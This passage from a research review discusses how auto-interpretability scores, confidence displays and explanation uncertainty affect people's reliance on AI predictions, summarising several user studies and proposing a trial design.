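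Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out the common scores. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged. In detection, the model only has to say whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether they fit the description. These last two methods use balanced accuracy:

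balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples judged correctly + share of inactive examples judged correctly)

If the model is right about 18 of 20 active examples and 3 of 5 inactive ones, the score is ½ × (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5. The score measures the accuracy of the predictions about texts, so 0.75 doesn't mean the description has a 75% chance of being right.

A high score may not depend on the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions. The active examples were usually 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest response in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, while the language models that read the description averaged 0.838.

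Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. A rule that only counted the marks, which relies less on this reconstruction, scored 0.969. This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also tested one scoring model on ordinary passages without the shortcut, where its simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions do contain information, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores them would get.

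A description can also predict a feature's activity well without being specific to that feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. If "plural nouns" had a detection score of 0.95 for one of those 101 features, the label would predict well when that feature is active, but it might predict the other 100 just as well. McCann proposes testing whether a description can be used to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one.

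Other features respond to less than their descriptions suggest. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a test in which a language model wrote new texts like those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People compared a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, and rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the others. An auditor who relied on a feature labeled "harmful requests" could therefore miss many harmful requests.

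To turn such a score into a probability, researchers would again need an event they can check. The figures from Tian and colleagues nearly provide one, since 94% of the features that scored at least 0.9 responded to more than half of the new texts. But the model that wrote those texts never saw the descriptions, so the 94% measures how consistently the features respond, not whether their descriptions are right.

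## User experiments that show prediction confidence with an explanation

An accurate confidence score is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Most experiments that test this show people the model's confidence in its prediction, because a prediction is much easier to check than an explanation. Far fewer show people how uncertain the explanation is.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

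Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the act of following its advice. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, point out that either can occur without the other. People who know nothing about a subject may follow a model they don't trust. Others may give the same answer as the model without considering its advice.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. People over-rely when they switch from a correct answer to follow wrong advice, and under-rely when they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

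In most experiments, people give an answer, see the model's prediction and then give a final answer. The agreement percentage is the share of final answers that match the model's. The switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the model's answer. If a doctor and a model initially agree about 70 of 100 patients, and the doctor adopts the model's answer for 12 of the other 30, the agreement percentage is 82% and the switch percentage is 40%. Neither percentage shows whether the doctor relied on the model appropriately, because that depends on which answers were correct for those 30 patients.

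Confidence scores can change people's questionnaire answers without changing their decisions. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) suggest that this may be because people change a decision only when their belief in the model passes a threshold. For example, a doctor might change a diagnosis only when at least 80% sure that the model is right. If a higher confidence score raises the doctor's belief from 65% to 72%, a questionnaire will detect the change, but the diagnosis will stay the same. People may also just repeat the number on the screen when a questionnaire asks how likely the prediction is to be right.

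### Confidence and explanations in an income task

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and did 20 practice cases before 40 real ones. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and the model's, and then learned the correct answer. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

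The experiment had eight groups of nine people. Half the groups saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing it. In half the groups, the model lacked the person's marital status, and the participants knew this. The cases were spread evenly over confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

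People used the model's answer more often when they saw its confidence (p = 0.035). The increase came from cases where confidence was above 80%. When it was below 60%, people who saw the score seemed to use the model's answer slightly less than those who didn't. People who didn't see the score used the answer about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

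A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of feature attributions. Zhang and colleagues thought the chart might reveal uncertainty, because no bar would stand out when confidence was low. But people who saw the chart switched to the model's prediction about equally often at all confidence levels. They switched significantly less often than people who saw the confidence score, and about as often as people who saw only the prediction.

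This second experiment had only nine new participants, whom the researchers compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment. A simple comparison of two groups of nine has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations or larger, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the chart. No group saw both the chart and the confidence score, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation adds anything to a confidence score.

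### Why better-calibrated trust may not improve accuracy

People who saw the confidence score relied on the model more selectively, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. People were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was low, so using their own judgment in those cases did not help.

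When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 28 cases. The model is confident in 8, of which it gets 6 right, and unsure in the other 20. The table shows how many of the 28 cases the person would answer correctly in the end.

| | Keep own answer | Always follow the model | Follow it only when it is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
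| Model right in 11 of the 20 unsure cases | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| Model right in 6 of the 20 unsure cases | 16 | 12 | 20 |

In the first row, someone who uses the confidence score exactly as intended does worse than someone who always follows the model. Selective reliance helps only in the second row, where the person knows things that the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from some of the models, but those models were still 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full model.

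Explanation confidence has the same limitation, because a warning that an explanation is probably wrong helps only if the reader has a better way to find out what drove the prediction.

### What an explanation adds to a stated confidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI was right 87% of the time. When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad.

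Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from law school admission tests, with about 100 people in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

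On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, the explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

The researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions themselves because no automatic method produced reasonable ones. They wrote short arguments for each option, including the wrong ones. These arguments didn't describe how the AI had reached its answer, but they still changed how people used its advice, so their influence must have come from plausibility rather than faithfulness.

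Another experiment suggests that people barely notice how well an explanation matches the model. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of a 97% accurate classifier reported the same average trust, 2.7, whether its explanations had high or low fidelity. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than fidelity did.

Explanations can still be worth showing because they can help people understand the model. Papantonis and Belle repeated the income task with 112 people, using a threshold of $100,000 to account for inflation. Showing the model's confidence was enough to improve accuracy, but explanations improved people's understanding of the model, both self-reported and objectively measured.

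The type of explanation may also matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 242 people who had screened loan or job applications with an AI's help. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation scored the features of the application, while a "model-centric" one gave rules or a summary of how the model worked. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83 and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46. Neither effect depended detectably on the other. The fitted equation implies these rates of correct decisions:

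| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

The figures are weaker evidence for the value of displaying confidence than they seem. They cover only cases where the AI was right, so anything that made people agree with it would count as an improvement. The experiment also had no group without a confidence score, and the applications on which the AI had high confidence may have been easier for people too.

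When the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect of the explanation depended on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among people who scored low on this trait, local explanations reduced how often they copied the wrong answer from about 28% to 11%. Among high scorers, they increased it from 17% to 24%. This result was based on 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the fitted equation, which implies that low scorers with a model-centric explanation copied the AI about 81% of the time in the hiring task. It is therefore too early to choose explanations by personality.

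### Stated confidence against a track record

Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people respond to several indications of how good a model is. Their 1,224 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. The researchers also told participants that the model had been 60% or 90% accurate on earlier data. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had got 55% or 95% of them right.

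Every group saw the same predictions in the next 20 cases, so any difference in trust had to come from the confidence scores or the accuracy figures. The table gives the effects of the higher confidence scores and the higher accuracy figures, in standard deviations.

| | Belief that the predictions are right | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
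| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Showing confidence changed what people said about the predictions, but the experiment did not detect a change in how often they followed them. Showing the model's track record changed both. However, 20 cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that gets 11 of 20 right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere between about 34% and 74%. Users who see a few good explanations might similarly ignore a low explanation confidence.

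Showing a number can also increase trust even when the number gives no reason for it. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a system's judgments about deceptive reviews more when they were told its accuracy, even if that was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Stating the 50% as a frequency almost removed the effect. But understanding the figure better may not be enough to improve decisions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or team performance.

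Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, compared percentages with a visual display of uncertainty. Their 196 participants imagined choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits. All first rated two models using only accuracy percentages. One model scored 99% in testing but 80% in validation, which suggested that it had memorised its data. The other scored 95% in testing and 90% in validation. Participants correctly trusted the second model more, by 0.7 standard deviations.

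About half the participants then saw a display that combined a global map of all the images, marked as certain or uncertain, with local examples of each. They gave higher ratings to the model with fewer uncertain images. That model's labels also made more sense, because the digits it marked as uncertain were the badly written ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of uncertain images from the effect of more sensible labels. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 said they had looked at the number of uncertain images and 29 said they had looked at the individual examples.

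The display made no significant difference to satisfaction or trust compared with percentages alone. Newen and colleagues used only questionnaires, and their percentages described whole models instead of single predictions. Their results may help someone choose between models, but they don't show whether either format helps people decide when to follow a model's advice.

### When the stated confidence is misleading

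In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles. A simulated AI, scripted to be right half the time, then gave its answer with high, medium or low confidence but no explanation. Its confidence fitted its answer on eight puzzles (high when right or low when wrong), did not fit on seven (high when wrong or low when right), and was medium on the other five.

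| | Label fitted the answer | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance, on the researchers' scale | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| People with a right answer who gave it up after wrong advice | 12% | 32% |
| People with a wrong answer who stayed wrong after right advice | 35% | 86% |

The last two rows show the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report, converted to percentages. The largest difference is in the bottom row, where a "low" label led most people not to follow correct advice, so understating confidence can do as much harm as overstating it.

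Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of puzzles "calibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong one time in five when it is 80% confident. They would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Every participant also saw both kinds of puzzle from the same AI, in the same order. The results therefore show that people follow confidence labels and perform worse when the labels are misleading, but not how people would perform with a calibrated system compared with a miscalibrated one.

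A 2022 study reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), it found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Both results can be true, because the effect depends on how accurate users are on their own. Suppose a model's predictions are right 75% of the time, and users follow them only when the screen shows at least 80%. Showing "85%" raises accuracy to 75% for users who are right 60% of the time alone, but lowers it to 75% for users who are right 80% of the time alone. Overstating confidence therefore improves accuracy only when users are less accurate than the model and too reluctant to follow it, and a developer will rarely know this about every user.

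People can partly learn what a system's confidence means. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates that participants began by assuming both that higher confidence meant higher accuracy and that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. Their judgments improved with experience, but such learning needs feedback, which users seldom get about explanations.

Good warnings can greatly reduce how often people accept an AI's mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged an AI's moves in a puzzle where it had to pick the piece that a person described. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the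 right ones.

But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to add the warnings. When they added them where the model's own estimates were most uncertain, the warnings could do more harm than good. On the moves in this experiment, those estimates had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Warnings about bad explanations would likewise need a score that distinguishes bad explanations from good ones.

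### Explanations that experts could check

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more skill and motivation than most online participants. In a quiz tournament, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. Each team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% on initial answers to 82% on final answers. A randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time.

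Stated confidence was little help when the agents' answers conflicted. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Different people had built the agents, so their confidence scores weren't directly comparable. When teams gave confidence as the reason for a decision, they were right 52.3% of the time. This figure is imprecise because they gave that reason in only 2.2% of the 1,440 decisions, or about 32.

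Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This is the main evidence that the quality of an explanation can matter more than the confidence shown beside it. But teams named explanations as their reason in only 4.4% of decisions, and far more often named agreement between the two agents (55%) or their own knowledge (35%). The researchers observed the games without varying the explanations, so agents may have cited clues more often on questions they found easy.

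The players sometimes judged explanations poorly. The best sign that an answer was right was whether its explanation showed an understanding of the question, which predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used wording close to the question's. Only citing evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

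A cited clue helps because a player can check it against the question, so it is evidence for the answer even if the agent didn't use it. The quiz results therefore support using explanations that people can verify, but they don't show that players could recognise a faithful account of an agent's reasoning.

### Why the results differ

Confidence changed people's decisions in the study by Zhang and colleagues but mostly not in the one by Rechkemmer and Yin. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people follow a model more on the predictions it is confident about, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared how much people follow models with high or low confidence overall. A doctor who sees 60% for one patient and 95% for the next can act on the difference, but has no such difference to act on if the system always shows about 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants also saw accuracy figures, and may have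 treated those as facts and the confidence as only an estimate.

The studies also measure improvement against different baselines. Bansal and colleagues compared people who had a recommendation and a confidence score with people who had no help, and Fregosi and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice. The gains in both studies therefore include the value of the advice itself. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the confidence score by giving the same kind of advice with and without it, and found no gain in accuracy. Their groups were small, and their participants had little knowledge that the model lacked, so a score could still help experts who can correct the model's mistakes.

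The confidence scores also differed in quality. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched its accuracy. The quiz agents' scores weren't comparable with one another, and Fregosi and colleagues made theirs misleading on purpose. It makes sense that people gained little from seeing confidence in the quiz, because the scores gave little information about which agent to believe.

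The effect of the stakes is harder to judge because they were low in all of these experiments. Participants could win a few cents per answer, a small bonus or a share of the quiz prizes. A doctor responsible for a patient might check doubtful advice more carefully, or might follow a confident system to avoid blame, but none of these studies tested either possibility.

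## User experiments that show the uncertainty of the explanation itself

Only a few experiments have shown people the uncertainty inside an explanation or about it, and the word "uncertainty" means different things across them.

| What the applicant reads | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Your income lowered your score by 12 points, give or take 5." | The effect of income could be anywhere from 7 to 17 points. |
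| "You would have been approved if your income were 40,000 to 45,000." | Any income in this range would have changed the decision. |
| "The model is unsure because your income is high but you have missed payments." | The prediction is doubtful, for the reason given. |

Only "give or take 5" expresses uncertainty about the explanation. The income range is a definite claim about the model, because every value in it leads to approval. The sentence about missed payments explains why the prediction is uncertain, and states that reason as fact.

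### How measurement error spreads to an attribution

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied error ranges on feature attributions with a model that uses five chemical measurements to predict a wine's quality on a scale from 0 to 100. Measurements can be slightly wrong, and the error carries over to the explanation. In a linear explanation, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by its measured value. If each percentage point of alcohol adds 2 points of quality and the alcohol reading could be off by half a percentage point, the score for alcohol could be off by 1 point.

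Show, one of their two techniques, displays this range by adding random errors to the measurements many times, recalculating the scores and reporting how far they spread. The range therefore reflects measurement error, whereas a BayesLIME interval reflects how few altered copies of the input the method has tried.

The other technique, Suppress, changes the explanation so that it depends less on doubtful measurements. It adds a penalty to the quantity that LIME minimises:

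Σ π(z) × (f(z) − wᵀz)² + λ × Σ (σ(d) × w(d))²

Here w(d) is the weight of feature d, σ(d) is the standard deviation of its measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature, the penalty multiplies the usual weight by S / (S + λσ²), where S is the sum of the feature's squared values, weighted by π. If S is 4 and λ is 1, a perfectly measured feature keeps its full weight and one with a σ of 2 loses half. With several features, the others take over some of the lost effect, as in this example from the paper:

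| Feature | Measurement error | Ordinary score | Suppressed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | ±1.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | ±0.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Acidity (pH) | none | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | none | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | none | +0.9 | +1.4 |

Suppression does not change how much the model relies on alcohol, so it can make an explanation less faithful. For one wine, it moved the alcohol score from −6.1 to −0.1, which hid how much alcohol had lowered the model's prediction.

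Wang and colleagues report simulations in which suppression often improved "expected faithfulness". This measure compares the explanation's prediction from a noisy measurement with the model's prediction from the accurate one, so an explanation can score better by ignoring noise even if the model doesn't ignore it. They acknowledge this mismatch. They also tried training the model itself to depend less on uncertain features, which avoids the problem but requires access to the model's training. They left this version out of the user experiments because it would have changed the predictions.

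### What people did with the error ranges

In interviews, 12 people from a university mailing list thought aloud while deciding whether to accept or reject wines. They always saw the measurement errors and the predicted quality with its own range, such as ±1.9. Most understood that uncertain measurements made the scores for those features uncertain. One said she had taken the ±1.9 for a random estimate until the ranges showed her where it came from, and that this made her trust the system more.

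Others misread the ranges. One man became less sure of the predicted quality because he thought the ranges on the scores added to the ±1.9 uncertainty, when they were already part of it. Another participant expected the ranges to add up to the total. For independent errors, the squares of the ranges add up, so ±1.5 and ±1.2 combine to about ±1.9 instead of ±2.7.

People also chose whichever end of a range suited them. Two cautious participants assumed the worst case and lowered their estimates, while another used the upper end to justify accepting a borderline wine. One woman believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the explanation gave the low taint a score of −0.1. When she saw that the score could be off by 1.0, she raised her estimate of the wine's quality by a full point. An error range may help people keep a belief that the explanation contradicts, which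 is a risk for any display of an explanation's uncertainty.

Most participants liked suppression. One said she no longer had to pay attention to measurement error, because she assumed the system had already accounted for it. Another wanted only partial suppression, since she couldn't tell whether the adjusted scores were accurate.

### The controlled wine experiment

Wang and colleagues then ran an online experiment and analysed the answers of 131 people. Each person used two of five versions of the system, with 15 wines per version. One version had no explanation, and the table compares the other four. Ratings run from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). "No clear change" means no significant difference from the ordinary explanation.

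| | Ordinary explanation | With error ranges | Suppressed | Suppressed, with error ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | no clear change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Helpfulness of the system | 1.86 | no clear change | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | no clear change | 1.74 | no clear change |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (no clear change) | 13.9 | 13.6 (no clear change) |
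| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no clear change | no clear change |

Adding error ranges to an ordinary explanation made people take three seconds longer per wine and brought no measurable benefit. Suppression raised trust and perceived helpfulness, and without error ranges it also improved decisions. The experiment also measured decision quality as the gap between a person's estimate and the wine's true quality. All the explanations reduced this gap compared with no explanation. The gap averaged 8.1 points with error ranges and 7.2 with suppression, but neither result differed clearly from that of the ordinary explanation.

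The gains from suppression are hard to interpret because the system was never wrong. Every wine was a close call, but the researchers chose only wines whose predictions fell on the correct side of 50, the cut-off for accepting a wine. Someone who always copied the system would have scored 15 out of 15, so anything that increased trust would have improved decisions. Wang and colleagues expect that suppression would also increase trust in wrong predictions.

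The test of error ranges was limited too. The same two features had the same amount of measurement error in every wine, so the ranges gave people little reason to trust one explanation more than another. Every version also displayed the measurement errors and the overall uncertainty, so the ranges could add little information. The researchers made many comparisons and used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.001), so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

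Averages may hide differences between people who tolerate uncertainty well and people who tolerate it badly. Among those who saw error ranges, the more tolerant group's estimates were on average 2.1 points from the system's, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant group. The less tolerant group was also much more confident with suppressed explanations (1.86) than with ordinary ones (0.64). This analysis was exploratory and relied on a short questionnaire.

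Wang and colleagues recommend showing error ranges once suppression has made them small, beside the unsuppressed explanation, which should be the main one. Neither kind of range measures confidence in the explanation, because a range such as "Alcohol +2.5, give or take 1" covers measurement error but not the chance that a linear explanation misdescribes the model.

### Ranges inside a counterfactual explanation

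A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart et al., 2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value for each feature with ones that give a range. In the experiment, 236 participants in four groups estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. One group received no explanation, and the other three received SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by €50,000.

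A wide interval gave people more information, since one range covers many possible houses. Its width didn't mean that the method was unsure, because the researchers set it themselves, at 10% of each feature's full range.

In the first part, people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation before estimating the true prices of 20 houses. Errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation. The reductions were about 0.12 with single-value counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP scores, but neither was statistically significant. The differences between the three types of explanation weren't significant either, so the result doesn't show that intervals are better than single values.

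In the second part, people guessed what the AI would predict for 20 more houses. This comes closest to testing whether they understood the model, and no type of explanation made a detectable difference.

In the third part, people decided for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than people who had received no explanations. But this effect disappeared for the half of the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten features. All the groups chose the AI for more than half of these houses, at similar rates. This is probably because people who can't see important facts have little basis for their own estimate, whatever explanations they have seen before.

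People made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the AI more often was generally sensible. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy or the quality of the explanations, so their experiment can't show whether intervals help people notice a bad prediction or a bad explanation.

### Medical experts and reasons for uncertainty

Some methods explain why a prediction is uncertain. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old smoker whom a model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The model's uncertainty was 0.916, and the paper's method attributed 0.48 of it to the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer wasn't enough and that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. Unlike the uncertainty score alone, an explanation like this can point to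 the information that would settle the question.

The method trains a second network to rebuild the patient's data from the prediction model's internal summary of it. Features that the network rebuilds badly count as uncertain, in proportion to their importance for the prediction:

uncertainty = Σ importance(d) × |real value(d) − rebuilt value(d)|, summed over features d

If a feature has 40% of the importance and its rebuilt value is off by 1.2, it contributes 0.48.

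Five medical experts tested the explanations on nine images of blood cells. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on the other three. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether this changed their confidence.

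Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four responses an expert became more confident in the wrong prediction, each time because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts about the image. Experts can apparently take such a match as a reason to trust the prediction.

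A sample this small can show that experts sometimes accept wrong predictions despite an uncertainty score, but not how often they do. If the 30 responses were independent, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 25% to 58%. The real uncertainty is larger because the responses came from only five people and six images. The study also had no comparison group. Everyone saw the explanation second and then answered a question about whether it had changed their confidence, and that question may have prompted some to report a change. The study justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the explanations improve doctors' judgment.

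### Reasons for uncertainty in fact-checking

A fact-checking model may be unsure because its sources disagree. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a method called CLUE to describe such conflicts. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for three verdicts (supported, refuted or neutral):

u = −Σ P(verdict) × ln P(verdict)

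Three equal probabilities give an uncertainty of 1.10, while 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.39. CLUE then uses the model's attention (internal weights that link words to one another) to find which pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence mattered to the answer. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the fact-checking model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

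To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the input. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. The correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was negative for explanations from an ordinary prompt (−0.03 to −0.13) and positive but weak for CLUE's explanations (at most 0.10).

Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt. They ranked a CLUE explanation first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. Because two of the three explanations were from CLUE, random ranking would have put one first 67% of the time. The preference for CLUE was therefore small for helpfulness and almost absent for overall quality.

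Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether explanations of a model's uncertainty change people's decisions. They randomly assigned 208 people to see CLUE explanations of the model's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, or no real explanation. Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. For each of eight claims, half of which the model had judged wrongly, people chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment and the CLUE paper, so it isn't additional evidence.

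| Share of cases in which people used the prediction | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| AI wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| AI certainty above 50% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| AI certainty below 50% | 46% | 50% | 44% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People in all three groups used correct predictions far more often than wrong ones, probably because they checked the evidence. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one.

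The explanations did change what people read. Without explanations, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. People seem to have used the explanations as a partial substitute for the evidence. This saves effort if the explanations are right, but makes errors in them more harmful.

One of the explanations in the experiment contains such an error. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. One evidence document contained a sentence denying that a professor had said this. The explanation correctly listed the sentence as contradicting the claim, but also listed part of it, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as supporting the claim. Readers couldn't tell whether the explanation faithfully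 showed a misreading by the model or reported a conflict that wasn't in the model's reasoning, because the only figure they had, the 31%, described the verdict.

### A trial of stated explanation confidence

There seems to be no published trial that tells people how likely an explanation is to be right and then measures their decisions, although a small one could easily have been missed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* comes close. It varied how well explanations matched a classifier, with 327 participants, but didn't tell them how likely the explanations were to be right. It also found that what people reported differed from how they acted, so a trial should measure decisions as well as trust.

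An experiment that shows people the uncertainty of an explanation would need explanations that researchers know to be right or wrong. Researchers could train a set of loan models, some of which rely on postcode, and collect explanations of the form "this model relies on postcode". Participants would act as auditors and use the explanations to decide which models to investigate, because deciding whether to grant a loan would mostly test their trust in the prediction rather than the explanation.

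Suppose each investigation deducts 10 points from an auditor's score and adds 25 if the explanation is right. Investigating then raises the expected score whenever the explanation is more than 40% likely to be right. If half the explanations have a calibrated confidence of 90% and half 30%, an auditor who investigates every model gains an average of 5 points per model, while one who investigates only the models at 90% gains 6.25. The confidence therefore adds at most 1.25 points per model on average, so researchers should set the points so that using it makes a larger difference to the score.

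At least four groups would be useful:

- One group sees the explanations alone.
- Another sees each explanation with its own confidence, 90% or 30%.
- A third sees "60%" beside every explanation. This is true on average but doesn't help to tell the explanations apart, so it shows whether people respond merely to the presence of a number.
- The last sees only the explanations with 90% confidence, which tests whether a hidden threshold works as well as a displayed number.

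Predictions should be wrong equally often whether their explanations are right or wrong. Researchers could then ask participants how likely each prediction is to be correct, and see whether a persuasive explanation still raises that estimate when the stated confidence in the explanation is low. They should also ask participants what the percentage refers to, because some will probably mistake it for the model's confidence in its prediction. Participants shouldn't be told after each case whether the explanation was right, since users of real systems seldom find out.

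The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. That is roughly three times the total number analysed in the wine experiment.

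## User experiments on wording, length and format, and records of real use
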